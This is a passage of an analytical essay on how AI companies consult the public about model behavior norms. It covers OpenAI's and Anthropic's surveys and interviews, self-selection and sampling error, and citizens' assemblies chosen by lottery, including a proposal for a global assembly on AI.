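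Asking people about specific cases could make the task easier. *How Democratic is Open AI's Democratic Inputs Program?* (Moats and Ganguly, 2024) questions the assumptions that participation must work at a huge scale and produce abstract principles. Teachers, for example, could discuss how a model should help with homework, which they can judge without reading 79 pages. But somebody would still have to combine their advice with advice from nurses or programmers, and decide what to do when the groups disagreed.

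Some people who favor participation share Himmelreich's preference for existing institutions. *Power to the People?* (2022) argues that some norms belong in law, and that exercises run by private companies can't replace democratic politics. Americans seem to agree, since 71% want government involvement and only 15% trust AI companies to decide how AI is developed and used. Laws can settle matters such as liability and child safety for every company at once, but they are unlikely to settle how warm a model should be or when it should disagree with a user. Companies will therefore keep making many of these choices, whether or not they consult anyone.

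## AI companies' surveys and open invitations on AI behavior

AI companies have so far consulted the public mainly through surveys. For three exercises between 2023 and 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic recruited samples of about 1,000 people each. In December 2025, Anthropic instead invited everyone with an account on Claude.ai, its chatbot's website, to be interviewed, and analyzed 80,508 interviews. The people interviewed were probably around half a percent of Claude's users, only slightly more than the turnout in Facebook's 2009 vote.

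### Two American samples in 2023

The Collective Intelligence Project, which develops ways for the public to guide technology, ran an early exercise with OpenAI. According to the project's *AI Risk Prioritization*, a demographically representative group of 1,000 Americans took part over two weeks in June 2023. They used AllOurIdeas, a website where people rank statements and add their own. Each statement completed a sentence that began "When it comes to making AI safe for the public".

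The top-ranked statement was about not relying too much on AI systems that neither the public nor researchers fully understand. Worries about overbearing regulation ranked lowest, probably partly because a person who thought AI was already too restricted had to fit that view into a sentence about making it safe. OpenAI had promised to consider the results, respond to them and join a follow-up discussion, which six participants attended.

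Later that year, Anthropic and the Collective Intelligence Project used public input to train a model. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues (2024) report in *Collective Constitutional AI* that they recruited 1,002 adults through the survey company PureSpectrum. The sample matched the US population in age, gender, income and geography, but PureSpectrum's tools did not let them match it by race.

Participants voted "agree", "disagree" or "pass" on short statements about how a chatbot should behave. They had to vote on 30 statements before they could write their own, which reduced duplicates and nonsense. Altogether they wrote 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

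Participants cast an average of 38 votes each. (The paper gives this average as 34, but that is the number of votes per statement.) If people could vote only on the 275 statements left after moderation, the ten most active participants, or the top 1%, cast at most 2,750 votes, 7% of the total. By comparison, the top 1% on BlueBoard, the Australian mental health forum, wrote 86% of the posts. The statements may have been less evenly spread than the votes. Participants wrote just over one each on average, but the average would be about the same if 100 people had written 11 each and the rest none. Readers can check how many statements each participant wrote in the anonymized data, which are public.

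Writing many statements gave participants little extra influence, because other people's votes decided which statements entered the model's constitution. Software grouped participants by how they had voted and found two opinion groups. For each statement, it estimated the probability that a random member of each group would agree, then multiplied the two probabilities.

Suppose one group contains 80% of participants and the other 20%. If 86% of each group supports a statement, it scores 0.86 × 0.86, or 0.74. If 95% of the larger group and half of the smaller one support a second statement, it also has 86% support overall but scores only 0.48. The lowest score that got a statement into the constitution was about 0.72, so only the first statement would get in.

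This way of scoring also protects against some kinds of participant skew. If too few members of one group take part, the group's share of the votes falls, but its probability still counts fully in the multiplication. The scoring doesn't protect people missing from the sample altogether.

Many of the missing people may have known nothing about generative AI. Huang and colleagues asked people whether they had read news about it or discussed it with family or friends, and excluded anyone unfamiliar with it, because a pilot without this filter had produced poor data. They assumed that the filter would not bias the sample much, since 58% of Americans had heard of or used ChatGPT by March 2023. But that figure suggests that the filter could have excluded about four in ten adults. If support for a principle was 20 points lower among those people, support among all adults was about eight points lower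 than in the sample. The filter may still have been the better choice, because a company can't make much use of answers from people who don't know what a chatbot is.

Huang and colleagues then trained one model on the public's constitution and another on Anthropic's own. The two performed equally well on language and math tests, but the first showed less bias on nine social dimensions. The participants' answers therefore changed how a model behaved, at least in an experiment.

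### OpenAI's study of 2025

OpenAI's *Collective alignment* (2025) covers about 1,000 people living in 19 countries. Participants had to be able to read English but could explain their answers in their own language. OpenAI doesn't report who recruited them, what they earned or how many people declined. About a third lived in the United States, leaving an average of 37 people in each of the other countries, too few to compare countries.

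Each participant reviewed between 5 and 20 prompts and did not have to read the Model Spec. OpenAI had chosen the prompts because people might reasonably disagree about the best response. Participants ranked four responses to each prompt and explained the ranking. OpenAI had generated three of the responses to reflect different opinions and the fourth with GPT-4o. Participants also scored a list of criteria that OpenAI had written and added their own.

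This is much easier than judging a long document. The limit of 20 prompts also prevented anyone from contributing hundreds of times more than others, as happens on forums. But it still allowed some inequality. If half the participants had reviewed 20 prompts and the other half five, the first half would have supplied 80% of the rankings.

OpenAI then had GPT-5 Thinking rank the same responses according to the Model Spec. Participants agreed with its rankings about 80% of the time. If agreement means putting two responses in the same order, random rankings would agree half the time, so 80% is a fairly good match.

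Participants never saw the Model Spec, so the 80% agreement figure does not mean that 80% of people approve of it. OpenAI warns that the model's training included data about human preferences, which probably affected how it interpreted the document. The model may therefore have agreed with participants partly because it had learned what people usually like. OpenAI could test this by having the model rank the responses without the Model Spec. If agreement stayed near 80%, the original figure would be weak evidence about the document itself.

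The disagreements were mostly about political content, sexual or graphic content, and criticism of pseudoscience and conspiracy theories. OpenAI had a researcher and an automated process look for changes to the Model Spec that would reduce them. It adopted some changes, postponed others and rejected the rest as wrong in principle or impractical. It also said that rules with higher authority were less likely to change, so the public has more influence over defaults than over hard rules.

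OpenAI acknowledges that the English requirement and other criteria biased the sample. Participants also judged each response without weighing wider consequences, such as how looser rules on erotica might affect children's safety. OpenAI did not show them the final proposals, so it can't be sure they would have supported the changes based on their answers.

### Anthropic's open invitation

For one week in December 2025, Anthropic invited everyone with a Claude.ai account to talk to a version of Claude that asked a set list of questions and followed up on the answers. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people want from AI* reports 80,508 interviews from 159 countries, in 70 languages. It doesn't mention paying participants. According to Anthropic, the interviewer was available only on free and paid personal plans, so people who used Claude only through an employer's plan couldn't take part.

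The interview covered people's hopes and fears for AI in general, including what they would have it do for them if they could wave a magic wand. It included no question about what rules Claude should follow, but some answers are relevant. About 27% of people worried that AI is unreliable, 11.7% that it is too restricted, and 10.8% that it is too agreeable. Almost equal numbers of people made the last two complaints, which call for partly opposite changes.

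Self-selection makes these percentages uncertain. If users who find AI too restricted were twice as likely as other users to accept the invitation, their true share of all users would be about 6% instead of 11.7%. If they were half as likely, it would be about 21%.

Overall, 67% of respondents had a positive view of AI, but Anthropic notes that they were active users who already found AI valuable, and that the interviewer asked about their hopes before their concerns. Anthropic's *What 81,000 people told us about the economics of AI* (2026) makes a similar point about self-selection. Users who dislike talking to chatbots were probably less willing to be interviewed by one.

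The countries were also unevenly represented. North America and Western Europe supplied about 38,000 interviews, nearly half of the total, while sub-Saharan Africa supplied about 2,000. This probably affected the results less, because the share of people without a positive view of AI ranged only from 24% in sub-Saharan Africa to 36% in Western Europe. Reweighting the regions could not move the worldwide figure of 33% outside that range.

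Claude's users also seem to differ from other AI users. Charles River Associates' *Three Bets on AI's Future* (2026), which analyzes app-store data up to December 2025, found that Google's Gemini had about 25 times as many mobile users as Claude, but Claude earned over 40 times as much per mobile user. This suggests that a much larger share of Claude's mobile users pay for it, and paying users probably rely on an AI model more than free users do.

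### What share of Claude's users took part

The 80,508 interviews are those Anthropic kept after filtering. Particle News' *Anthropic's 81,000-User Survey Finds AI Users Chase Productivity* reports 112,846 responses before filtering. Some of the people Anthropic left out had not answered the question about concerns.

The number of people entitled to take part is much less certain. Anthropic did not publish user numbers at the time, according to AI Directory, which lists several outside estimates. These produce very different turnout figures:

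| Denominator | Number | Turnout (112,846 responses) | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monthly users of the mobile app, December 2025 | 7.38 million | 1.5% | Leaves out people who used only the website |
| Monthly users of the website, early 2025 | 18.9 million | 0.6% | Out of date by December |
| Both figures added together | 26.3 million | 0.4% | Counts people who used both twice |
| Website "visitors", December 2025 | 176 million | 0.06% | Probably counts visits instead of people |

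The highest and lowest figures are the least plausible. Many people use Claude only on the website, so 1.5% is almost certainly too high. If the 176 million were visits and each person visited ten times that month, there were 17.6 million people and turnout was 0.6%, the same as in the second row. A reasonable estimate is around half a percent of monthly users. Turnout would be lower as a share of all accounts, some of which are inactive, and higher as a share of people who used Claude during the week of the invitation.

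Facebook's best turnout was 0.38% of active users, in a vote that took a couple of clicks. Anthropic's interview attracted a slightly larger share, even though it took longer. People could answer without studying anything, because they already knew their own hopes and fears, and some may have enjoyed talking about them whether or not Anthropic acted on what they said. In the calculus of voting, C (the effort of taking part) was higher than on Facebook, but D (the satisfaction of taking part) was probably higher too. If Anthropic had asked its users to compare two drafts of Claude's constitution, C would have been much higher still and most people would have enjoyed it less.

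A single invitation can't show whether turnout would collapse. To find out, Anthropic would have to invite everyone several times with similar questions and count the responses each time.

### Random invitations since April 2026

On April 22, Anthropic (2026) announced the Anthropic Economic Index Survey, which instead invites a small random selection of users each month. Their personal accounts must be at least two weeks old. Those invited see a banner on the website or in a desktop app, or get an email if they mainly use Claude on a phone. The same AI interviewer then talks to them.

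Random invitations make participation much easier to measure, because Anthropic knows how many people it invited and can calculate the share who responded. It can also compare one month with the next to see whether interest is falling. Only invited users can respond, so a campaign can't flood the survey with supporters, as the registration drives did in ICANN's election.

Users are also less likely to tire of the requests if only a sample is invited each time. If Anthropic invited 10,000 of 20 million users each month, the average user would get an invitation once every 167 years. Inviting everyone every month would mean 12 requests a year, and many people would soon ignore them.

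But people still choose whether to accept the invitation, and someone who opens Claude once a month is more likely to miss the banner than someone who opens it every day. Suppose that a third of the people invited use Claude daily and that 10% of them respond, compared with 2.5% of everyone else. Daily users would then make up two-thirds of the respondents. Anthropic can see how often the people it invited use Claude, so it could correct this by giving each daily user half the normal weight and everyone else double.

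Anthropic says it may combine interview answers with aggregated data on how people use Claude. Such data can't correct for differences in opinion between people who use Claude in the same way, and they can't represent anyone who never had an account. Most former users will also miss the invitation, and some may have left because they disliked how Claude behaved.

The monthly survey covers work and the economy, so it doesn't yet provide evidence on AI behavior norms. In March 2026 Anthropic also announced interviews on a more relevant topic, how Claude affects a small group of users' well-being over time. Anthropic could use the survey's random invitations to ask about a specific rule, such as when Claude should disagree with a user. If it published how many people it invited each month as well as how many responded, outsiders could see whether interest was falling.

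### Why a paid sample keeps its size

Survey companies normally pay people for each questionnaire they complete. This payment is part of D, like the voting rewards in some DAOs. A person who earns $5 for a 20-minute survey has a reason to take part even if they are certain the company will ignore the results.

The recruiter also keeps inviting people until it has enough. To get a sample of 1,000, it has to invite 5,000 people if one in five accepts, or 50,000 if only one in fifty does, unless it offers more money. The published sample is 1,000 people in either case, so its size doesn't show what share of those invited accepted.

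Paid samples therefore can't suffer a turnout collapse like the one in Belo Horizonte, where the number of online voters fell by 95% in public view. If people lose interest, the company has to pay more to recruit them, and outsiders don't see the added cost. A sample of 1,000 people paid $5 each costs $5,000 plus the recruiter's fee, and a large AI company could easily pay several times that. The number of participants will fall only if the company commissions smaller surveys or stops holding them.

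Turnout is also a poor measure of such a sample's quality. A thousand people are 0.001% of the 100 million daily ChatGPT users that Fortune assumed, a far smaller share than voted in any of Facebook's ballots. Yet a truly random sample of 1,000 would usually reflect users' opinions to within about three percentage points, while the opinions of Facebook's 668,872 voters could have differed much more from those of its users overall.

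As in DAOs, paying people to participate gives them no reason to learn about the subject. When Huang and colleagues ran pilots without example statements, participants were often confused and suggested things outside the scope of the exercise. People paid a fixed amount per survey also earn more per hour if they hurry. Some may have a chatbot write their comments, in which case the company would be collecting a model's output rather than people's views on how models should behave.

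### Who joins a panel

Many paid samples come from opt-in panels like the one YouGov used for the Anthropic Public Record. Quotas make such a sample resemble the population in age or education, but they can't correct for whatever made people sign up. Panel members have spare time, consider small payments worth the effort, and must be willing to give personal information to companies. This willingness is a particular problem for surveys about AI, because people who refuse may have different views on how a model should treat private information.

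Suppose 30% of the population strongly dislikes sharing data with companies, and these people are a third as likely as others to join a panel. They would make up only 12.5% of its members. A survey of the panel on whether a chatbot should remember what users tell it would greatly underestimate the opposition, even if the sample matched the population in age and income.

Despite this weakness, a panel has an advantage over an open invitation to talk about AI, which attracts people who already want to talk about AI. People join a panel to answer surveys on many subjects, often before they know what the next one is about. A panel survey can lose this advantage if its invitation reveals the subject or if it screens people for an interest in AI.

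### Who chooses the questions

Organizers of a survey can influence its result as much as participants can. In *Collective Constitutional AI*, the organizers wrote 21 example statements to start the discussion, seven of them based on principles that Anthropic already used. They then removed or combined about three-quarters of all statements. Many were duplicates or nonsense, but others were proposals they considered unsuitable for a constitution, such as one that the AI should report illegal activity, which they removed because the model had no way to do so.

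The organizers also decided how much of the public's input to use. They took the highest-scoring statements until they had 95 different ideas, the number in Anthropic's own constitution, because they wanted the two to be similar in length for training. A longer constitution would have included more statements that the two opinion groups disagreed about. Huang and colleagues describe these decisions as subjective.

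Participants had even less control in OpenAI's 2025 study. They could suggest their own criteria for a good response, but OpenAI chose the prompts and generated the responses. A user who cared most about something the prompts did not cover had little chance to raise it. Anthropic's interviewees could talk freely, but only in reply to general questions about their hopes and concerns. The Cambridge computer scientists criticized Facebook for controlling the options on its ballots, and a company has at least as much control over a survey.

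Letting participants write their own statements reduces this control but makes the results harder to use, because someone has to decide which statements mean the same thing and which are practical. In OpenAI's study and Anthropic's interviews, models did some of this sorting. OpenAI admits that automated steps can be hard for people to interpret, and that a process with many of them may not seem legitimate.

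### When the public doesn't notice

In Facebook's vote of June 2012, 297,883 people voted to keep the existing documents, and they could see that Facebook adopted the new ones anyway. Newspapers reported it, and privacy groups complained. OpenAI also rejected some of the changes drawn from its 2025 survey, but only about 1,000 people had taken part. They had ranked responses without seeing the proposed changes, so they could not easily tell whether OpenAI had followed their advice.

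Most users never hear about such a survey. If each of OpenAI's participants had told 20 other people, about 20,000 would have known, or 0.02% of 100 million users. A company can therefore ignore a survey with much less risk of protest than it could ignore a vote. Users who don't know about a survey also have no particular reason to trust rules based on it, however well the sample represents them.

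Huang and colleagues and OpenAI both released participants' answers, so independent researchers can run some checks on whether the changes reflect what people said. Facebook's vote totals did not allow this, because they showed how many people opposed a set of documents but not which parts those voters disliked. Even with published answers, a researcher who finds a problem still has to get the attention of users who never knew about the survey.

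AI companies could easily tell every user what a sample of people had recommended about a rule and whether the company had followed the advice. Anthropic already uses banners to invite people to interviews, and it could use another for this. Most people would probably ignore the message, but those who cared about the rule could object.

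## Random selection and citizens' assemblies: who accepts and what can be corrected

A company that wants to know what its users think of a rule can invite everyone and count whoever answers, or it can ask a small random sample. The sample is often much more accurate, even if hundreds of times as many people answer the open invitation. But most people decline random invitations too, so organizers of citizens' assemblies, in which randomly selected people study an issue and make recommendations, have developed ways to correct for who accepts.

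### Sampling error and self-selection

If a pollster picks n people purely at random and all of them answer, the usual margin of error for a percentage is

1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n)

where p is the true share. The result should fall within this margin in 19 samples out of 20. For 1,000 people and an evenly divided population, the margin is 3.1 percentage points. The size of the population hardly matters. Meng (2018), in *Statistical Paradises and Paradoxes in Big Data (I)*, compares this to tasting soup, since a spoonful from a well-stirred pot is enough whatever the size of the pot.

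A larger sample reduces this kind of error, but it may do little about self-selection. Meng, a statistician, derived an identity for the total error:

error = ρ × √((1 − f)/f) × σ

The error is the sample's average minus the population's. Here ρ is the correlation between taking part and holding the opinion, f is the share of the population that takes part, and σ is the standard deviation of the opinion. For a yes-or-no question that divides people evenly, σ is 0.5. The identity is algebraic, so it holds for any sample as long as people answer truthfully. Random sampling works because it keeps ρ small, at around 1/√N for a population of N people.

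In Facebook's vote of December 2012, 668,872 of one billion users took part, so f was 0.00067 and the middle term was 38.7. We don't know ρ for that vote, because nobody asked the non-voters what they wanted. If we assume ρ was 0.005 and users were evenly divided, the error was 0.005 × 38.7 × 0.5, or 9.7 percentage points. A random sample of about 27 people would typically be just as accurate. The usual formula would have given the vote a margin of error of only 0.12 points.

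The assumed correlation of 0.005 is not extreme. Meng estimated a negative correlation of about this size for people who said in a large 2016 survey that they would vote for Donald Trump. On Facebook, 0.005 would mean that people on one side were about 1.5 times as likely to vote as people on the other. For an evenly divided population to produce the actual 88% majority, people on the winning side would have had to be more than seven times as likely to vote. The majority may therefore have been real, but the count can't establish its size.

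Researchers can't calculate ρ from participants' answers alone either, because it also depends on the views of people who didn't take part. Vaccination was a rare case where they could check against official figures. *Unrepresentative big surveys significantly overestimated US vaccine uptake* (Bradley, Kuriwaki and colleagues, 2021) compared three surveys of American adults with official counts of first doses of COVID-19 vaccine. A survey on Facebook drew about 250,000 responses a week, yet by May 2021 it overestimated vaccination by 17 percentage points. In April, its estimate was only as accurate as one from a random sample of fewer than ten people. A Census Bureau survey with about 75,000 responses per round was 14 points too high. A third survey had only about 1,000 respondents per round, but the official figure lay within its margin of error in ten of 11 rounds.

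The small survey drew on a panel that the polling company Ipsos recruited by mail from random addresses, and Ipsos gave tablets and internet access to members who lacked them. But the Facebook survey also invited a random selection of the site's active users, so random invitations are not enough if the people who answer differ from those who don't. Demographic weights may not solve the problem, since it remained after the Census Bureau weighted its results by race and education.

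### From letters to a panel

Sortition means choosing decision-makers or advisers by lottery. For a citizens' assembly, organizers first send letters to thousands of randomly chosen people or households. Some countries have population registers that organizers can use. The United Kingdom and the United States don't, so organizers there use postal lists, which underrepresent rural areas, Hispanic households and households that don't speak English, according to *City Sampling for Citizens' Assemblies* (2025).

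People willing to serve reply with their age, gender, education and whatever else the organizers ask for. These volunteers form the pool. The organizers then set quotas that roughly match the population, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and a computer program randomly selects a panel that meets all the quotas.

Suppose 500 people volunteer for 100 seats, and 75 of them (15%) belong to a group that makes up 30% of the population, such as people who left school early. To match that 30% share, the organizers have to select 30 of the 75, so each member has a 40% chance of selection. The other 425 volunteers compete for 70 seats and have a chance of about 16%.

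The second group's lower odds offset its higher rate of volunteering. If the organizers sent 10,000 letters in proportion to the population, 3,000 went to the first group and 7,000 to everyone else. Thirty of the 3,000 got a seat, as did 70 of the 7,000, so people who received a letter had the same 1% chance on average in both groups. But the quota can't make the first group's 75 volunteers typical of the 2,925 people in that group who did not reply.

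### How many accept, and why others decline

Typically, 2% to 5% of people invited to join a citizens' assembly accept, according to *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021). Some assemblies have slightly higher rates. For Climate Assembly UK in 2020, organizers wrote to 30,000 households, and about 1,750 people volunteered for 110 places, equal to 5.8% of the households but a smaller share of the adults living in them. In 2003, the Canadian province of British Columbia sent about 23,000 letters for an assembly on its voting system. About 1,700 people, or 7%, said they were interested, but only 964 came to a meeting where the organizers drew the names.

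For a 2017 study, the political scientist Vincent Jacquet interviewed 34 people about why they had turned down invitations to three assemblies in Belgium. Some put their family and private life first, had no free time on the dates or disliked speaking at public meetings. Others felt they did not know enough, distrusted politics altogether or thought the assembly would have no influence.

Organizers can address some of these reasons for declining by paying members, providing childcare and offering different dates. It is harder to persuade people who distrust politics, and those who doubt that the assembly will have influence may be right. If people who decline for these two reasons also want different policies, the assembly will be too trusting of the institution that organized it. An AI company that recruited an assembly would have the same problem with people who distrust AI companies.

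Interviews with 34 people show the range of reasons for declining an invitation but not how common each one is. An organizer could measure the effect of one reason, doubt about the assembly's influence, by promising a random half of those invited that the sponsor will follow the assembly's advice or explain publicly why it won't. A higher acceptance rate in that half would mean that this doubt had kept people away.

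### Choosing fairly among the volunteers

A panel usually has to meet many quotas at once, so even finding one that works is difficult. Older programs added one person at a time, avoiding choices that seemed likely to break a quota later. They usually found a valid panel, but nobody controlled each volunteer's chance of being selected.

Flanigan and colleagues tested such a program, called LEGACY, on data from ten real assemblies. In one, 1,727 volunteers competed for 110 seats, so their average chance of selection was 6.4%, but LEGACY gave at least one of them a chance of no more than 0.03%. People with several traits that were common among the volunteers had the lowest chances. They were more likely than others to volunteer, but not by nearly enough to make up for this. In the median assembly, the least favored volunteer's chance was less than a hundredth of the average. To make up for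 that, this person would have to be more than 100 times as likely to volunteer as the average person, which is impossible when response rates are 2% to 5%.

The researchers' own program, LEXIMIN, maximizes the lowest chance any volunteer has of being selected, then raises the second-lowest as far as possible, and so on. It starts with a few valid panels and calculates how likely each should be to make the volunteers' chances as equal as possible. It then adds another valid panel that would improve the result and recalculates, until no panel would help. Finally, it draws one of these panels at random, using the calculated probabilities. In the assembly with 1,727 volunteers, LEXIMIN raised the lowest chance to 2.6%. Across the ten assemblies, the lowest chance was between 26% and 65% of the chance every volunteer would have had without quotas.

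LEXIMIN also made it possible to hold the draw in public. For an assembly in Michigan, the organizers prepared a list of 1,000 panels numbered 000 to 999, and lottery machines picked the three digits. Each volunteer could look up how many of the panels they were on. A company that selected users this way could show that it had not handpicked people who agreed with it, although volunteers would still have to trust its list of applicants.

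Because LEXIMIN uses only a small number of panels, some pairs of volunteers may always appear together and others never. Volunteers can also manipulate the draw. de Azevedo and Gölz (2026), in *Maximally Random Sortition*, cite a proof that volunteers who misreport their traits can make their own selection almost certain as the pool grows. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (2024) addresses this problem together with fairness and openness to public checks. Other papers, including *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025), plan for members who leave after the draw.

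De Azevedo and Gölz propose giving every valid panel the same chance. Their idea is easy to explain as drawing the required number of volunteers at random and starting again if the panel breaks any quota. Repeating this until a panel passed would take far too long, so their program, MAXENTROPY, uses shortcuts that lead to the same odds. It found a panel for 78 of 86 real assemblies. Under certain assumptions, it also resists lying as well as any method can.

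This approach is less fair to some individuals. In the 47 assemblies where the researchers could compare the programs, the least favored volunteer had an average chance of being selected of 3.4% under MAXENTROPY and 8.0% under LEXIMIN. But MAXENTROPY's panels contained more varied combinations of traits. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (2020) points out that separate quotas for each trait don't guarantee this variety. For example, a panel of 100 could have 50 women and 30 people under 35 but no women under 35.

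### Traits without a quota

De Azevedo and Gölz also tested what happens when organizers overlook a trait. They removed the quotas for one trait at a time, such as age, and checked how often the resulting panels still met them. MAXENTROPY's panels did so more often than LEXIMIN's, mainly because LEXIMIN's list often contained no panel that met the missing quotas. A better lottery can therefore make a panel resemble the pool more closely in traits the organizers overlooked, but it can't make the pool resemble the population.

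For an assembly on AI behavior norms, interest in AI is the most obvious trait to worry about. Suppose 20% of people in every age, gender and education group follow AI closely, and 12% of them accept an invitation, compared with 3% of everyone else. The overall acceptance rate is 4.8%, which is normal for an assembly. But half of the volunteers follow AI closely, so about half of the panel will too, even if the panel matches the population in age, gender and education.

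Organizers can reduce this error by asking volunteers about their interest and setting a quota for it. Climate Assembly UK did something similar when it selected members partly by how concerned they were about climate change, with targets based on a national opinion poll. An assembly on AI could set quotas for how often people use AI and whether they want its development slowed. The organizers would need reliable figures for the whole population, and the polls that provide these are also affected by non-response.

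A quota for interest would also leave a smaller version of the same problem. People who don't follow AI but are willing to discuss it for three weekends are unusual among those who don't follow it. They may have more free time or more confidence in their own judgment, and organizers can't set a quota for every such trait. Still, the right quota can remove the largest known difference, which no open vote does.

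### Do people want to be involved?

Low acceptance rates could mean that most people don't want a say. John Hibbing and Elizabeth Theiss-Morse made the best-known case for this view in *Stealth Democracy* (2002), using focus groups and a 1998 survey of 1,266 American adults. In the survey, 86% agreed that elected officials would help the country more if they stopped talking and took action, and 60% agreed that compromise in politics is really selling out one's principles. About three in ten would have left decisions to independent experts, and a similar share would have left them to successful business people.

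Hibbing and Theiss-Morse concluded that most people dislike political debate and would rather not think about most issues. On this account, people ask for more power mainly to stop politicians from serving themselves, and would gladly leave decisions to leaders they trusted. This would explain why Americans overwhelmingly want guardrails on AI but rank it low among the issues they care about. An independent board might satisfy them better than an assembly.

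Michael Neblo and four colleagues replied in *Who Wants to Deliberate—And Why?* (2010) that people may avoid politics because of how it currently works. They asked people in one large national sample how interested they would be in a hypothetical discussion session, and invited people in another to a real online discussion of immigration with their own member of Congress. About a dozen members of the House of Representatives took part.

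Willingness was much more common than the skeptics' account implied. It was also higher among people less likely to take part in ordinary party politics, including younger people and those with lower incomes. This reverses the usual pattern, in which the people who already participate most are the first to accept new opportunities.

The study by Neblo and colleagues is better evidence on this question because it tested what people did when given a real opportunity. A person can agree that politicians talk too much and still be willing to talk to one. But the opportunity was unusually attractive, since an online session with a member of Congress takes about an hour and few people ever get to question one directly. An assembly takes several weekends, and reading a company's rules for its model is less exciting. We can't predict from either study how many people would accept an invitation to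 an assembly on those rules.

Random selection also gives people who accept an invitation a much better reason to study the issue. In 2026, 40 randomly selected residents of Snohomish County in Washington State met over three weekends to advise their county government on its use of AI. They put in more than 1,000 hours in total, about 25 each, and approved 35 of more than 50 proposed recommendations, according to New America's *Assembling in the Age of AI*.

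If the share in favor is equally likely to fall anywhere between 40% and 60%, one member of a 40-person panel has about a 1 in 8 chance of deciding a vote, compared with 1 in 200,000 for one of a million voters. Rational ignorance therefore mostly disappears once a person has a seat, provided the county is likely to follow the panel's advice. Before the draw, people have little reason to study the issue, so most of the learning has to happen at the assembly.

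### A global assembly on AI

Some researchers want to use random selection for decisions about AI that affect the whole world. Landemore and Tang (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, propose a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of AI companies and national governments. Hélène Landemore is a political theorist at Yale, and Audrey Tang was Taiwan's first minister of digital affairs.

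Their essay responds to Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who called in September 2026 for slowing the improvement of AI models. Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed within hours. Landemore and Tang argue that agreement between executives isn't enough, because the companies are competing within a larger race between the United States and China. Each side fears that if it slows, the other will take the lead.

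They compare the situation to a stag hunt, a problem from game theory. A group of hunters can catch a stag only if everyone cooperates, but each hunter can catch a hare alone. Everybody prefers a share of the stag, so a hunter goes after a hare only if they doubt the others will stay. Suppose that a share of the stag is worth 10, a hare is worth 3, and a failed stag hunt is worth nothing. With two hunters, each should cooperate if they are more than 30% sure that the other will. With six hunters who decide independently, each has to be about 79% sure that any given other hunter will cooperate.

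Landemore and Tang conclude that companies and governments need assurance more than a world authority that can force them to slow down. Independent evaluators could check whether each company is keeping to an agreed pace. But an evaluator hired by a company and using that company's own risk thresholds can't reassure a rival government, so Landemore and Tang also want a witness whom all sides find credible.

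This argument depends on the race being a stag hunt. If a government would rather win the race than see everyone slow down, it will keep racing even when it is certain the others would stop. An assembly could still put public pressure on that government, but assurance that the others would stop would make no difference.

Governments also might not trust a random sample of the world's people. In an assembly of 100 with seats in proportion to population, India and China would each have about 17 or 18 members, and the United States would have four. American officials might not accept that assembly's advice on companies based in their country. Giving the United States more seats would make its agreement more likely, but the assembly would be less representative of humanity.

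The organizers would also need to be credible. *“Co-construction” in deliberative democracy* describes how, for France's climate convention, the prime minister named the two co-chairs of the committee that set the agenda, and they appointed 13 other members. The world as a whole has no equivalent of a prime minister to make such appointments. Landemore (2026), in *How To Give Everyday People A Say In AI Governance*, suggests that the United Nations convene the final assembly.

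That essay, published a month before the one with Tang, sets out a three-stage plan. First, companies would use their chatbots to ask people worldwide what AI should and should never do, and AI models would draft a global constitution from the answers. People would then discuss the draft online. Finally, local and national assemblies would feed into a global one that could approve, change or replace the text. The constitution would not be legally binding, but Landemore hopes it would gain influence over time, as the Universal Declaration of Human Rights has done. *Why picking citizens at random could be the best way to govern* (Landemore, Sorota and Tang, 2023) made an earlier case for random selection. The Citizens' Track on AI campaign also wants to make such assemblies part of international AI governance.

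Landemore's plan starts with chatbots because they are fast and already reach a huge number of people. ChatGPT alone had 900 million weekly users in February 2026. If half a percent of them answered, roughly the share of Claude's users who took part in Anthropic's interviews, OpenAI would have 4.5 million responses, but the size of the sample would not correct for self-selection. Landemore accepts that the participants may be unrepresentative and that the models may distort what participants say, so the later stages matter a great deal to the plan. The first stage could also use random invitations, as Anthropic's monthly survey does.

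An assembly would still need experts to establish the facts. Most people can judge how much risk is acceptable in return for some benefit, but 100 randomly chosen people can't work out in a weekend why a model evaded its safeguards. *What an AI citizens' assembly should and should not decide* (2026), a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, suggests that an assembly could set limits in advance on what officials may do in an emergency, and later judge whether they acted legitimately.

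### Must everyone else defer?

In *Democracy without Shortcuts* (2020), the philosopher Cristina Lafont argues against giving an assembly the final decision, even if it perfectly represented the public when it first met. Members hear evidence and change their minds, so by the end they may hold opinions that most of the public doesn't share. If a government then follows the assembly, everyone else has to accept conclusions they haven't had the chance to think through, which Lafont calls blind deference.

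Similarity between members and the public doesn't remove the problem. A member may have the same age, job and education as a person at home but different values. Voters can choose a politician who shares their values and vote against that politician later, but they can't do either with someone picked by lottery. Lafont thinks assemblies can help people challenge a law or see where informed opinion differs from their own, but she objects to letting them bypass public debate.

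One reply is that people already defer to juries, regulators and many other bodies they did not choose, and AI users already defer to companies. According to Landemore, a small team at Anthropic wrote Claude's constitution with input from the model and a few outside experts, but not from the public. An assembly would at least be more representative than that team. This is a good argument for replacing the company's judgment with an assembly's, but deference to the assembly would be no less blind.

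Michael MacKenzie and Mark Warren gave a better reply in 2012, arguing that people can have good reasons to trust an assembly without repeating its work. If 80 of 100 ordinary people with no stake in the outcome reach the same conclusion after hearing both sides, someone with no time to study the issue has a reason to trust that conclusion. A 52 to 48 split is a much weaker reason. But people can judge this only if they know that the assembly took place, how its members were chosen and how they voted.

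A referendum can also return the decision to the public. In 2017, 64% of the members of Ireland's Citizens' Assembly voted to allow abortion without restriction as to reason. The following year, 66.4% of voters supported removing the constitutional ban, with a turnout of 64% of registered voters. Nobody had to defer to the assembly, because every voter could vote against the change. But Irish people had debated abortion for decades and had firm opinions about it. A referendum on how a chatbot should handle conflicting instructions would probably have very low turnout, which is the problem random selection was supposed to solve.

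Organizers can instead let everyone contribute while the assembly is still meeting. When 50 randomly selected residents of a district in Seoul discussed climate policy, other residents could send in their opinions online. According to the Cooperative AI Foundation's *Supercooperation*, AI helped them express their views clearly, sorted the submissions to show which opinions were widespread, and summarized them for the assembly. This lets other residents object before the decision. But the people who write in are again volunteers, and the most common opinion among them may not be the most common in the district, so the assembly should treat their submissions as arguments to consider.

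## Deliberative polls run for technology companies

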